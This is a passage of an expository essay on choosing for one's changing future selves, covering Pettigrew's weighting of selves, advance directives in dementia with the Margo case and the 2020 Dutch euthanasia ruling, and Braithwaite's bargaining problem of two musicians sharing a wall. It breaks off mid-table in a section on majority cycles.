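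Some changes of opinion are neither discoveries nor errors. Fernando's partner Franklin wants to give part of his pension to health charities but expects to prefer educational charities by the time he retires. He regards both views as reasonable. If there is a correct utility function, he should treat his later opinion as evidence about it. How much weight he should give that opinion depends on how reliable such opinions are, as an example by the philosophers Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec shows. Ten people with the same evidence judge a long series of claims. On every claim, nine of them agree and are right and the tenth is wrong, but nobody can predict who the tenth will be. Each person is therefore right 90 per cent of the time.

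Suppose you judge 100 claims to be true and compare each judgment with that of another person in the room, picked at random. You would be right about 90 of the claims, and the other person would be the odd one out, and so disagree with you, on about 10 of those. You would be wrong about the remaining 10, and the other person would disagree with you on all of them. So when the two of you disagree, you are right only half the time, and your confidence should fall from 90 to 50 per cent. If the other person agrees with you, it should rise to 100 per cent. Franklin could in principle treat his retired self as another judge in the room. He would then act on his own revised estimate, without having to compromise between two sets of values.

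Pettigrew rejects this solution, though he finds it beguilingly simple. He accepts that some facts about value are objective, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but he objects that the solution requires far too many of them. There would have to be a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, whether independence is better than conformity, and whether a life among books is better than a life in nature. There would also have to be facts about how much better one option is than the other. Ana and Ben differed only about the relative size of a gap, and a single correct function would make at least one of them mistaken.

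This argument makes such a function seem implausible, but does not prove that none exists. A defender could reply that there are many precise facts nobody will ever know, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach. But people at least know how they would count sand. If two people disagree about how much better physics is than music, it is hard to think of anything either could show the other to settle the matter. Each would have to act on their own estimate, so the correct function could exist without giving them a shared standard in practice.

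A more modest claim is that the truth about value rules out some utility functions and permits many others. Pettigrew leaves room for a version of this if people's own values are imprecise. One option would then be objectively better than another only if every permitted function ranked it higher. This standard would not depend on anyone's attitudes, and it would rule out destroying the world to protect a finger. But it would not settle Fernando's choice if some permitted functions favoured charity and others favoured his children.

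### Leaving the choice to the present self

Decision theorists usually judge a choice by the utility function the person has when choosing. By that rule, Fernando should opt in. The rule need not be shortsighted, because if Fernando cares now about what he will want at seventy, his present preferences already include that concern.

The philosopher Sarah Moss raised this point, and Pettigrew concedes that it would be right if utilities only summarised preferences. He holds instead that utilities explain preferences, which lets Fernando distinguish between how much he values the donation now, how much he will value it later, and what he should do given both. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because even on the summary view Fernando has to work out how much to care about his later wishes before he has a settled preference for a utility function to summarise.

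The main objection to the rule is that it makes the present self a dictator. A person could abandon her present values only when doing so served them. Someone with a mild preference for staying childless, and no present concern for what she would come to value, could never adopt a child on the grounds that she would come to love being a parent. Making the retired self the dictator would be no better, since it would disregard everything Fernando cares about now.

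Pettigrew adds an argument about fairness, which also explains why he treats beliefs differently from values. Suppose one person decides for a group whose members share values but have different beliefs. She listens to everyone and then relies on her own updated beliefs. The others may think she is wrong, but they can't call her unfair, because they are all trying to get at the truth. They could call her unfair if their values differed from hers and she overrode them. Pettigrew concludes that a person should rely on her present beliefs but combine her present utilities with those of her other selves.

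### Averaging the selves

In his own proposal, Pettigrew compares a person to an institution, such as a university, whose members change over the years. The present self is like its chief executive, who makes decisions on behalf of everyone and will later hand over to a successor. The person evaluates each outcome by taking a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to it. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value of this average, using her present beliefs for the probabilities.

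Take just two selves and suppose that they measure utility on the same scale. Opting in is worth 10 to the present Fernando and 2 to the retired one. Opting out is worth 4 to the present Fernando and 9 to the retired one. If the present self has a weight of w and the retired self has the rest, the averages are:

- Opting in: 10w + 2(1 − w)
- Opting out: 4w + 9(1 − w)

Opting in wins if 6w is greater than 7(1 − w), which means that w must be greater than 7/13, or about 0.54.

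| Weight of the present self | Opting in | Opting out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Opt in |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 | Opt in |
| 7/13 | 6.3 | 6.3 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | Opt out |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.0 | Opt out |
| 0 | 2 | 9 | Opt out |

The threshold depends on assuming a common scale. Doubling the retired self's numbers to 4 and 18 leaves the preferences they represent unchanged but raises the threshold to 0.7. We can't use the lottery procedure to choose between the two pairs of numbers, just as we can't use it to compare Ana's utilities with Ben's.

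A person may also not be enough like a group for the fairness argument to apply. A colleague whose values you ignore can complain, but the retired Fernando doesn't exist yet, and when he does, he will be the same man who signed the form. The comparison is easier to accept if one agrees with Parfit about the nobleman. Even if it fails, Fernando may have good reason to give his later values some weight, since he will have to live with the decision.

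### How much weight should the retired self get?

Pettigrew sets the weights using Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness. Two selves are closely connected if they share many memories, beliefs, experiences and values. Parfit used this idea to defend caring less about one's distant future, much as people care less about a stranger than a close friend. Retired Fernando will have forgotten much of what is on Fernando's mind today and will have different values, so he gets less weight. Pettigrew concludes that Fernando should probably opt in.

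He also argues that some past selves deserve weight. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in music and is about to study physics. If her younger self stayed in to study while her friends went out, so that she would have a good choice of careers later, Blandine now benefits from that sacrifice. She may owe it to her younger self to give some weight to what she wanted, as a granddaughter might for a grandmother who went without for her sake.

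Counting shared values as well as shared memories is meant to prevent a fanatical future self from dominating the decision. Suppose the retired Fernando would value opting out at 30 instead of 9. With fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4, opting out would win by 14.4 to 6.8. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for Fernando to give in merely because his later wishes are more extreme. On his account, those wishes also get less weight because they are further from Fernando's present ones, and he says the two effects balance out.

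Whether they do depends on how quickly the weight falls. Let G be the amount by which the retired self prefers opting out. Opting in wins only if the retired self's weight, divided by the present self's, is less than 6/G. This ratio must be below about 0.86 when G is 7, and below about 0.21 when G is 28. So the retired self's relative weight must shrink at least as fast as his preference grows. A rule with this property would protect Fernando from fanaticism, but it would also let him ignore a later self who had come to care deeply about something for good reasons.

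Weights based on connectedness also change as a person ages. With a weight of 0.6 on his present self, Fernando opts in today. When he retires, his retired self becomes the present one, and if that self then has the weight of 0.6, opting out scores 7.0 and opting in scores 5.2, so it matters that the scheme is binding. The average also does not give Fernando's different selves a shared standard, because each of them calculates a different average.

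Like Carla, someone whose ranking reverses in this way could lose money to a trader who charged him for each change of mind. Pettigrew denies that this makes such a person irrational, since he may never meet such a trader. Fernando could avoid the reversal by giving all his selves equal weight throughout his life. But Pettigrew thinks people who did this would feel alienated from their own decisions, because selves they barely recognise would count as much as the one who has to choose.

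Equal weights also favour adapting one's values to one's circumstances. Suppose Aneri has one past, one present and one future self. Police work is worth 2 to the first two and would be worth 18 to the future self, while conservation work is worth 6 to all three. With equal weights, police work averages 7.3 and conservation work 6, and police work stays ahead as long as the future self's weight is above a quarter. That may be acceptable for a career. But the same numbers could describe someone who can either campaign against an oppressive government or train himself to admire it, and with equal weights, training himself would be the better option. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, but notes that this would not cover milder cases, where we would say a person had sold out.

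Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the theory gives Fernando little practical guidance. Rationality, on this theory, requires only that his weights sum to one, so he can justify either option by picking suitable weights. Any further guidance has to come from the advice about connectedness, which Pettigrew offers as a guide to what is reasonable.

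Burri tests that advice by reversing the case. In the published version of the book (2020), the retired Fernando will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri's Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but she expects to prefer giving it to charity once she retires. Connectedness favours her present self just as it favours Fernando's, so the advice implies that she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values are morally better and should therefore have more weight.

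Burri points out that Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this because he never claimed that his list of considerations was complete. She thinks this flexibility limits how much guidance the book can give, although she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. Accommodating the case also creates a problem for anyone who hoped to build a standard from a person's own utilities, because saying that Fernanda's later values are better, or that admiration for an oppressive government should count for nothing, requires a way to rank values that does not come from averaging her selves. The single correct function was meant to provide such a ranking, among other things. A partial ranking might be enough for Fernanda, but it is less clear that it would settle the original version of Fernando's case, in which the money goes to his children.

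### Being glad or sorry afterwards

When a choice changes what someone values, being glad of it later may not show that she chose well. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that child and would not wish for a different one, so she can truly say that she will be glad she did it.

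It would clearly be a mistake for her to go ahead on this basis. Pettigrew explains that she would be equally glad if she waited, because she would love the other child as much. Her later selves' approval therefore favors neither choice, so her present preference for a child without the risk decides the matter. A later self's approval is weak evidence for a choice if the other choice would have earned the same approval.

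The philosopher Krister Bykvist described the opposite problem in a 2006 paper, *Prudence for Changing Selves*. A man is deciding whether to marry, and he knows he will come to prefer whichever option he rejects. Neither choice seems able to be best by his own standards.

Pettigrew's method still gives an answer. Suppose that if the man marries, he will value his marriage at 7 and the single life he gave up at 9. If he stays single, he will value single life at 3 and the marriage he missed at 5. The method counts only the value each later self puts on the life he actually has, so it compares 7 with 3. If the man is indifferent now, he should marry, even though he will wish he hadn't.

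Pettigrew has an example in which this seems right, though it sounds paradoxical. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with lemon sorbet. Another makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and it comes with chocolate ice cream. You will prefer chocolate whichever pill you take, but you should take the first, because you will enjoy the sorbet and would hate the chocolate. The reply is convincing for desserts, because both later selves are tasting something and their pleasure is fairly easy to compare. For marriage, it depends more on the assumption that the 7 and the 3 are on the same scale.

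### Values that nobody can know in advance

Paul has a more basic objection to calculations of this kind. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way. A scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room cannot know what it is like to see red until she leaves. For some people, becoming a parent is like this. They can read novels about it and look after their friends' children, but they cannot know what it will be like for them. They therefore can't know what utility to assign to it, so they cannot choose by calculating expected utility.

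Paul's objection applies to the view that people should deliberate by consulting how much they value each outcome, which is Pettigrew's view. It does not affect some other versions of decision theory. If utilities only summarise preferences, a person can learn them from her own choices. And if a rational choice is one that in fact maximises expected utility, she can choose rationally without knowing that she has done so.

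He replies, as several other philosophers have, that people can treat their own utilities as one more thing they are uncertain about. Suppose parents' reports suggest that parenthood has a utility of −12 for 30 per cent of people, 3 for 60 per cent and 10 for the remaining 10 per cent. If you have no other evidence about yourself, its expected utility for you is 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. You can compare this with the value of remaining childless, even though you have no idea what being a parent is like.

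Paul accepts that people can base the decision on statistics about strangers, but thinks it would then be inauthentic because it would not rest on the person's own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about the person's own values, so using them is unlike adopting the majority's moral opinions, which may have nothing to do with what she values. Paul suggests that people instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else that matters to them. Someone who wants a child, for example, usually cares about much more than discovery.

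Moss worries instead that such statistics do not amount to knowledge. The figures for all parents may not hold for adoptive parents, or for parents with little family support, and in her view only knowledge can give someone a reason to act. Pettigrew points out that the same would be true of a doctor who knows that a treatment cures 98 per cent of patients and makes the rest much worse. If Moss is right, the problem affects many ordinary decisions, not only those about experiences that change people.

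Uncertainty about later values can also make a decision easier. Fernando has been treating his change of heart as certain, but long-term studies show that people differ in how much they change. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that he will come to value opting in at 2 and opting out at 9, and that otherwise he will keep his present values of 10 and 4. His retired self's expected utilities are then 6 for opting in and 6.5 for opting out. Opting in is the better option if his present self's weight is more than 1/13, or about 0.08. If the chance of a change is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent, opting in is better whatever the weights are.

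## A directive written before dementia

An advance directive is a document in which a competent person states what care she wants or refuses, in case she later becomes unable to decide. As with the form Fernando signed, her earlier wishes can conflict with her later ones. Fernando will at least understand his form when he retires, even if he regrets it, but someone with advanced dementia may not remember signing anything. Someone else has to choose between her earlier and later wishes, and her life may depend on the choice.

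### Margo

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease, whom he called Margo. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped from day to day. She painted the same simple shapes again and again, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up her case in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. He imagined that years earlier, when fully competent, Margo had left a directive asking not to be treated for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Should her doctors give them to her?

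Dworkin's answer depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences, such as eating well or walking in the woods, and in avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests concern what makes a life good as a whole, such as raising children well or achieving something in one's work. People can be wrong about their critical interests, and they may regret having spent years on something trivial even if they enjoyed it.

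Margo clearly has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. Dworkin held that she also still has critical interests, although she can no longer think about them. If she had always cared about independence, a long period of dependence could make her life worse as a whole, even if her days were pleasant. The earlier Margo could judge this, and her directive records her judgment.

Dworkin also argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejected the view that we should respect people's choices because they usually know best what is good for them, since we also let people make choices that we, and sometimes they, think are bad for them. That view would give the directive little authority, because Margo wrote it without knowing what dementia would be like. On Dworkin's view, someone who has lost the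 capacity to shape her life in this way can't make a new autonomous decision, so her last competent decision still stands. A competent person can revoke her directive at any time, but Margo's enjoyment of her sandwiches does not revoke hers.

Dworkin accepted that doctors might have other reasons to treat her, such as finding it unforgivable to let someone die who plainly enjoys her life. But he insisted that treating her would violate her autonomy.

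The earlier Margo had a utility function that ranked whole lives, including how they end, while the present Margo has at most one that ranks experiences. Dworkin makes the earlier function the standard. The fact that she once had those preferences doesn't by itself explain why they should outrank her present ones, so his argument also needs the claim that judgments about a whole life have more authority than likes and dislikes.

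### The patient who is there now

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disputed this in a 1995 article, *Dworkin on Dementia*. She mainly objected that withholding treatment would harm the present Margo for the sake of values she no longer cares about. She also doubted that most people are as concerned with the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposed. Many take life as it comes, and those who write directives often know little about dementia at the time.

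There is some evidence that people do not want their earlier wishes to bind so strictly. *Enough*, a critique of living wills (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004), cites two large American studies that asked patients about resuscitation. In the two studies, 71 and 78 per cent preferred to leave the final decision to their family and physician rather than have their own stated preferences followed. A doctor who applies a directive to the letter may therefore be giving it more authority than the patient intended. This doesn't refute Dworkin, since choosing to delegate is also a way of exercising autonomy.

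Dresser also drew on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. If dementia destroys enough of the psychological connections between the earlier and later Margo, the earlier one may have been refusing treatment for someone else. Parfit used the same idea to defend the young Russian nobleman's wishes against the older man's. Here it seems to count against the earlier wishes, because Margo arguably had no right to refuse treatment for another person. The cases may differ because the nobleman was giving away land he expected to own, while Margo was deciding about someone's survival.

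Dresser thinks decisions should depend on what the patient's life is like for her now, including her pleasures, her distress and her prospects. This doesn't quite make the present Margo's utility function the standard, because other people assess her experiences and could overrule her if she refused a painless treatment that would spare her great pain.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, whereas Dworkin and Dresser had seemed to assume that patients like Margo have only experiential interests left. Valuing something is different from merely wanting it. Someone who wants a cigarette may be happy to lose the craving, but someone who values helping others thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect may depend on living up to it. She can have both of these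 attitudes without remembering her past or surveying her life as a whole.

One of Jaworska's examples is a patient known as Dr B, who scored poorly on cognitive tests. He regarded a psychologist's research as a serious scientific project and was proud to take part, but he avoided the group activities at his day centre, which he considered filler. Jaworska thinks his carers should respect these values even if he can't work out how to act on them, and that they can work that out for him.

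On Jaworska's argument, a patient's present values have authority for as long as she has any. If Margo once valued intellectual achievement and now values being kind to the people around her, her present values should guide her care. The argument doesn't cover a patient who has only likes and dislikes left, and Firlik's description leaves it unclear whether Margo is such a patient. There is also no sharp line between wanting and valuing, so her carers might disagree about which utility function to use.

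### The Dutch ruling of April 2020

Dutch law allows doctors to end a patient's life on request if they meet requirements of due care. It also lets a competent person aged 16 or over make the request in writing, in case she later becomes unable to express her will. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court, the Hoge Raad (2020), considered whether a physician may act on such a document when the patient has advanced dementia. A district court had found that a physician who did so acted with due care and committed no crime. The Procurator General, a senior legal officer at the Supreme Court, appealed "in the interest of the law", a procedure for clarifying what the law means.

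The court held that physicians may act on such requests. Its reasoning was that the law expressly provides for a request made in advance, and that losing one's will through dementia is one of the situations it covers. While the case was pending, a minister had told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that all six requirements of due care apply to written requests as well. The court agreed that every requirement applies, but said that doctors and judges must interpret them to suit the special circumstances of advanced dementia. It set out several conditions:

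- The document must specifically ask for the patient's life to end in a situation where she can no longer express her will because of advanced dementia.
- The physician must consider more than the wording, including other circumstances that reveal what the patient intended.
- The physician can't grant the request if the patient's behaviour or words show that her actual condition is not the one she described.
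- The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Usually this means physical suffering from another illness, but there may be signs that the dementia alone is causing unbearable suffering.
- There is reason to consult two independent physicians beforehand instead of one.

The court found no error in the district court's decision and dismissed the appeal. It added that such cases would always involve very difficult considerations and never have an obvious outcome, as legislators had foreseen when they passed the law.

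Under these conditions, the earlier patient's wishes determine whether there is a valid request. The later patient's words and actions count partly as evidence of whether she has reached the state her earlier self had in mind. This is closer to Dworkin's view than to Dresser's, because the court does not ask whether the later patient has formed a new preference. But she must also be suffering now, and no directive can waive that requirement. A contented patient like Margo would not meet it, even if her directive had clearly asked for euthanasia.

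A physician who meets all the conditions may grant the request but doesn't have to, so the ruling doesn't make the directive binding in the way Fernando's pension form is. The ruling also concerns ending a life on request, so it doesn't decide whether Margo's doctors may give her antibiotics she refused in advance.

After the ruling, ministers wrote in a letter of July 2020 (Tweede Kamer, *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, 2020) that the debate centred on whether a patient must confirm the request orally and whether a doctor must always inform a patient who lacks capacity. The regional committees that review every case of euthanasia then revised their guidance. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert to their code, explains that a doctor may treat the written directive as the request that the law requires. That November, the newspaper article *Wilsverklaring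 krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (NRC, 2020) reported the committees' announcement that a directive would remain valid even when a patient with deep dementia no longer knows what she is saying.

### How stable are treatment wishes?

Dworkin's argument is strongest if a directive records what its author still wanted when she lost the capacity to decide. If people often change their minds without updating the document, a directive may not reflect even the earlier self's final view.

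*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, a review by Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), includes 24 studies with enough data to calculate how many wishes stayed the same over time. In 17 of them, more than 70 per cent of patients' wishes were stable. Wishes to forgo treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it, and people who had planned their care in advance changed their wishes less than others.

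The reviewers did not pool the results into one estimate because the studies used different questions, intervals and definitions of stability. Some percentages were of people and others of individual wishes, and the two can differ greatly. If ten people each answer ten questions and each changes one answer a year later, 90 per cent of the answers are stable, but nobody has kept all ten answers the same.

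Fagerlin and Schneider report an earlier pooled estimate, from eleven studies, in which 71 per cent of preferences were stable (range 57 to 89 per cent). They conclude that almost a third of preferences for life-sustaining treatment changed over periods as short as two years. But their source is an unpublished manuscript, so readers can't easily check how such different studies were combined. By coincidence, 17 out of 24 is also 71 per cent, but that is a share of studies rather than of wishes, so it doesn't confirm the earlier estimate.

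Even a correct percentage would not show how many people had changed their values. Fagerlin and Schneider describe an experiment in which 201 older people considered the same treatment described in different ways. When it was described negatively, 12 per cent chose it, compared with 30 per cent when it was described positively, and 77 per cent changed their minds at least once. This resembles Carla's conflict between her choice and her price more than a change of values over time.

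Other changes are temporary. In a study of 18 women in a natural childbirth class, preferences shifted towards avoiding pain during active labour. After the birth they shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia next time. Patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment also fell after a stay in hospital and had almost recovered three to six months later. Someone who signed a directive in the week after leaving hospital might record a wish that would soon pass. She might also fail to correct it later, because people have trouble noticing that their views have changed.

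*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients, is less reassuring than the 2014 review. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The first two interviews were at most six months apart, and the longest study followed patients for six years. Among the 15 studies of good quality, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional interview. Study length made no clear difference.

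Part of this instability comes from how it was defined. Murali and colleagues counted any change at any point as instability, and when a study reported several figures they used the highest. If people had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer each time a researcher asked again, 80 per cent would be stable after one repeat but only 26 per cent after six. *The stability of treatment preferences*, a study of 104 patients with advanced cancer, reports a smaller drop, from 81 per cent with stable preferences after one month to 68 per cent over the whole follow-up.

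Some changes in preference also reflect new or mistaken information. In one trial of heart failure patients included in the 2025 review, those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards wanting aggressive treatment. Their values may have stayed the same while they were wrong about what the treatment could achieve.

The best evidence for stability over a long period comes from *National end of life treatment preferences are stable over time*, which compares older Americans' answers in 2012 and 2018. When asked about life-prolonging treatment, 86 per cent gave the same answer both times for a scenario of severe disability, and 76 per cent did for one of severe pain. Many answers would have matched by chance, however, because only about 16 per cent of people wanted treatment in the disability scenario and 27 per cent in the pain scenario. If people had answered at random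 in those proportions, about 73 and 60 per cent would have given the same answer twice. People who had refused treatment in 2012 were more consistent, with 92 and 86 per cent agreement, but refusal was also the more common answer and so more likely to be repeated by chance.

Few studies cover anything like dementia. In one that did, summarised in *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, 50 older people judged various states of poor health twice, 5 to 16 months apart. For states such as being unable to reason or remember, between a quarter and a third moved from judging the state worse than death to judging it better. The sample was small, but a directive like Margo's depends on this judgment. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found a lack of studies of people over 80,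 an age at which dementia is common.

All of these studies rely on people who can answer questions about their treatment. The studies can show how well a directive still matches its author's wishes before severe dementia, but not how much authority it should have afterwards. Even if everyone's wishes stayed the same until they lost capacity, Dworkin and Dresser would still disagree about Margo.

### Weighing Margo's selves

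Pettigrew's proposal for Fernando, which averages the utilities of a person's different selves, could give both Margos some say. Pettigrew (2023) applies the idea to directives in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, a short essay written after a panel on dementia, though he presents his conclusions as initial thoughts. He denies that there is a core or real person whom the later self might betray. The self with dementia belongs to the person just as much as the earlier selves did, so we need a reason to give the earlier ones priority.

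One possible reason to respect earlier wishes is that earlier selves made sacrifices. Suppose a woman's directive leaves her estate to her family, but after developing dementia she wants to leave it to a charity that a carer has told her about. Her earlier selves worked and saved to build up the estate, so perhaps she owes their wishes some respect. This reason is less convincing for a lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed, or a vegetarian who starts asking for meat. The vegetarian gave up some pleasure, but it isn't clear why that should oblige her later self to go without meat. Pettigrew notes that people can acquire obligations from sacrifices they never asked others to make, such as paying the taxes that fund public services, but he leaves open when this happens.

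Another possible reason is that dementia makes a patient's preferences less reliable. Pettigrew answers by separating beliefs from values. Someone with dementia may misjudge what will happen if she refuses a treatment, and carers can help by supplying the information she lacks, but her values may still be legitimate. He compares her to the adults with lifelong cognitive disabilities whom he has worked with for twenty years at an evening club. Their carers help them find ways to get what they want, but are rarely tempted to replace their aims. He adds that a former lawyer who now loves colouring and dancing may be paying proper attention to pleasures she used to overlook.

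The comparison supports treating a patient's present values as her own, much as Jaworska does. It doesn't show that her earlier values have lost their claim, because no one at the club once held different values and wrote a directive based on them.

Suppose the earlier Margo assigns utilities of 2 to treating the pneumonia and 7 to withholding treatment, while the present Margo assigns 8 and 0. If both sets of numbers are on the same scale, treatment has the higher weighted average when the earlier Margo's weight is below 8/13, or about 0.62.

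| How to set the weights | Earlier Margo's weight | Treat | Withhold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore past preferences | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | Treat |
| Favour the self who is ill now | 0.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 | Treat |
| Favour the self who signed | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | Withhold |
| Count 50 years before dementia and 5 since equally | 0.91 | 2.5 | 6.4 | Withhold |

Pettigrew advised Fernando to give his present self more weight than distant ones. By that rule, the doctors should withhold treatment if the present self is the healthy Margo who signed the directive, but treat her if it is the Margo who now has dementia. Fernando had the same problem, but his form was binding, whereas Margo's doctors need to know whether hers should be. They are not any of her selves, so they can't use the rule to decide which self counts as the present one.

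The present Margo's utilities are also harder to obtain than Fernando's. She may be unable to understand a question about gambles, so her doctors would have to infer them from what she seems to enjoy. If they decided that her pleasure in life is worth 4 instead of 8, treatment would be the better option only if the earlier Margo's weight were below about 0.44.

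## Two musicians who share a wall

Weighing the earlier Margo against the present one required a scale that both selves shared. Neighbours who quarrel also need a shared scale, and both can object to the result. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, worked through a case small enough to calculate. Luke and Matthew live in adjoining flats and hear everything through the wall. They have the same single hour free each evening. Luke likes to play classical music on the piano, and Matthew likes to improvise jazz on the trumpet. Neither can move out or stop the other from playing, so they ask a philosopher how to divide the evenings fairly.

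Braithwaite assigns each man a utility for the four things that can happen on an evening:

| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

Each man likes playing alone best and listening to the other second best. Luke prefers silence to both instruments at once, and Matthew has the opposite preference. As with Ana and Ben, each column has its own scale, so Matthew's 10 is not necessarily more than Luke's 7.

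### How Braithwaite divides the evenings

Braithwaite recommends that Matthew play on 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke on the other 17. He derived this split from the geometry of a parabola, but readers need only arithmetic to follow the reasoning.

Evenings when both play or neither plays are wasted, because both men would rather have either one of them play alone. If Luke plays alone on a fraction t of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest, Luke's average utility is 4 + 3t and Matthew's is 10 − 7t.

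Braithwaite needs a common unit to compare the two averages, and he looks for one in what each man could do without an agreement. A man's prudential strategy is the mix of playing and not playing that guarantees him the highest average, whatever his neighbour does. Luke's is to play on a quarter of the evenings, picked at random, which guarantees him an average of 3.25. Matthew's is to play on a fifth of them, which guarantees him 2.8. A man's counter-prudential strategy is the mix that most limits the average his neighbour can reach. Luke's is to play on nine evenings in ten, and Matthew's is to play on five in eight.

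If Luke switches from his prudential to his counter-prudential strategy while Matthew stays prudential, Luke gains 2.21. If Matthew switches while Luke stays prudential, Matthew gains 2.76. Braithwaite treats these two gains as equal, which makes one of Luke's units worth 1.25 of Matthew's.

He then asks who would have the upper hand if they failed to agree. With Luke's utilities multiplied by 1.25, Luke's utility minus Matthew's is:

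- Only Luke plays: 8.75 − 3 = 5.75
- Only Matthew plays: 5 − 10 = −5
- Neither plays: 2.5 − 1 = 1.5
- Both play: 1.25 − 2 = −0.75

Luke wants this difference to be high and Matthew wants it to be low. Each man improves his relative position by playing, whatever the other does, so they both play every evening and Matthew is ahead by 0.75. Braithwaite looks for the division of solos that preserves this lead. If t is Luke's share of the solos, this requires (10 − 7t) − 1.25(4 + 3t) = 0.75, so t = 17/43. Each man then gains about 5.23 of the common units compared with both playing every evening.

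Aristotle had treated a just share as a matter of ratios. Lucas (1959) observes in *Moralists and Gamesmen* that Braithwaite wanted a scale for measuring exactly how much a fair share is.

### Why should Matthew get more?

Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less. If talks break down, he can keep playing with little harm to himself, while Luke suffers. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that giving people shares according to their power to threaten is not a conception of justice. In Rawls's variation on the case, Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays the violin. Braithwaite's method then lets Matthew play as often as he likes.

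The division of evenings depends heavily on the starting point. If we measure each man's gain starting from silence instead of noise, Luke begins with a lead of 1.5, and the same method gives him 26 evenings and Matthew 17. Someone who thinks neighbours are entitled to quiet would start there, but we can't tell from the two utility functions what neighbours are entitled to.

The common unit is also hard to defend. Braithwaite supports it mainly with symmetries in the geometry, and it isn't clear why either man should care about those. If we instead set each man's worst outcome to 0 and his best to 1, and otherwise follow Braithwaite's method, Luke gets only 7 evenings in 23.

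Some bargaining theories don't compare the men's utilities. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should maximise the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. Doubling one man's utilities doubles every product, so it doesn't change which division has the highest product. If both men would play without an agreement, the product is (3 + 3t)(8 − 7t), which is highest when t is 1/14, so Luke would play once a fortnight. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution, in which each man gets the same fraction of the largest gain he could hope for.

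| Method | Luke's evenings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 in 14 | 7% |
| Braithwaite, with worst and best at 0 and 1 | 7 in 23 | 30% |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 4 in 11 | 36% |
| Braithwaite | 17 in 43 | 40% |
| Taking turns | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| Braithwaite, starting from silence | 26 in 43 | 60% |

Actual negotiations could lead to yet another outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* points out that the result of bargaining can depend on its rules. If one musician could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, he could demand every evening for himself, and the other would be better off accepting than having them both play at the same time.

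Barry (1979), in *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, criticises Braithwaite's solution and its rivals for assuming that utility is the thing to distribute. He thinks it should be opportunity. The simplest way to share opportunity equally is to take turns, which doesn't require anyone to know how much Luke hates the trumpet. Taking turns has a drawback, though, if one man hardly cares about playing and the other loves it.

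Another problem is that the men's tastes may change. *The Calculus of Happiness* (The Spectator, 1955), a review of the lecture, objected that Luke and Matthew cannot predict their own whims, which might upset the ruling the next day.

### Rankings and majority cycles

Asking the musicians only for their rankings would not avoid these problems. Each man ranks both solos above noise and silence, but they put the two solos in opposite orders, and the rankings contain no other information that could decide between them.

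Rankings can also hide what matters most. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example from the economist David Pearce in which four of five children in a kindergarten prefer x to y. Each of the four gets 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. The rankings would be the same if y gave the fifth child one more toy instead of a cure.

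When three people rank three options, there may be no majority winner. Adding a third neighbour could not cause this problem with Braithwaite's four outcomes, because Luke and Matthew both prefer either solo to the other two outcomes. So suppose instead that Nora moves in upstairs and the landlord offers to pay for one improvement.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
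| Luke | Soundproofing | Garden studio | Lower rent |
| Matthew | Garden studio | Lower rent | Soundproofing |
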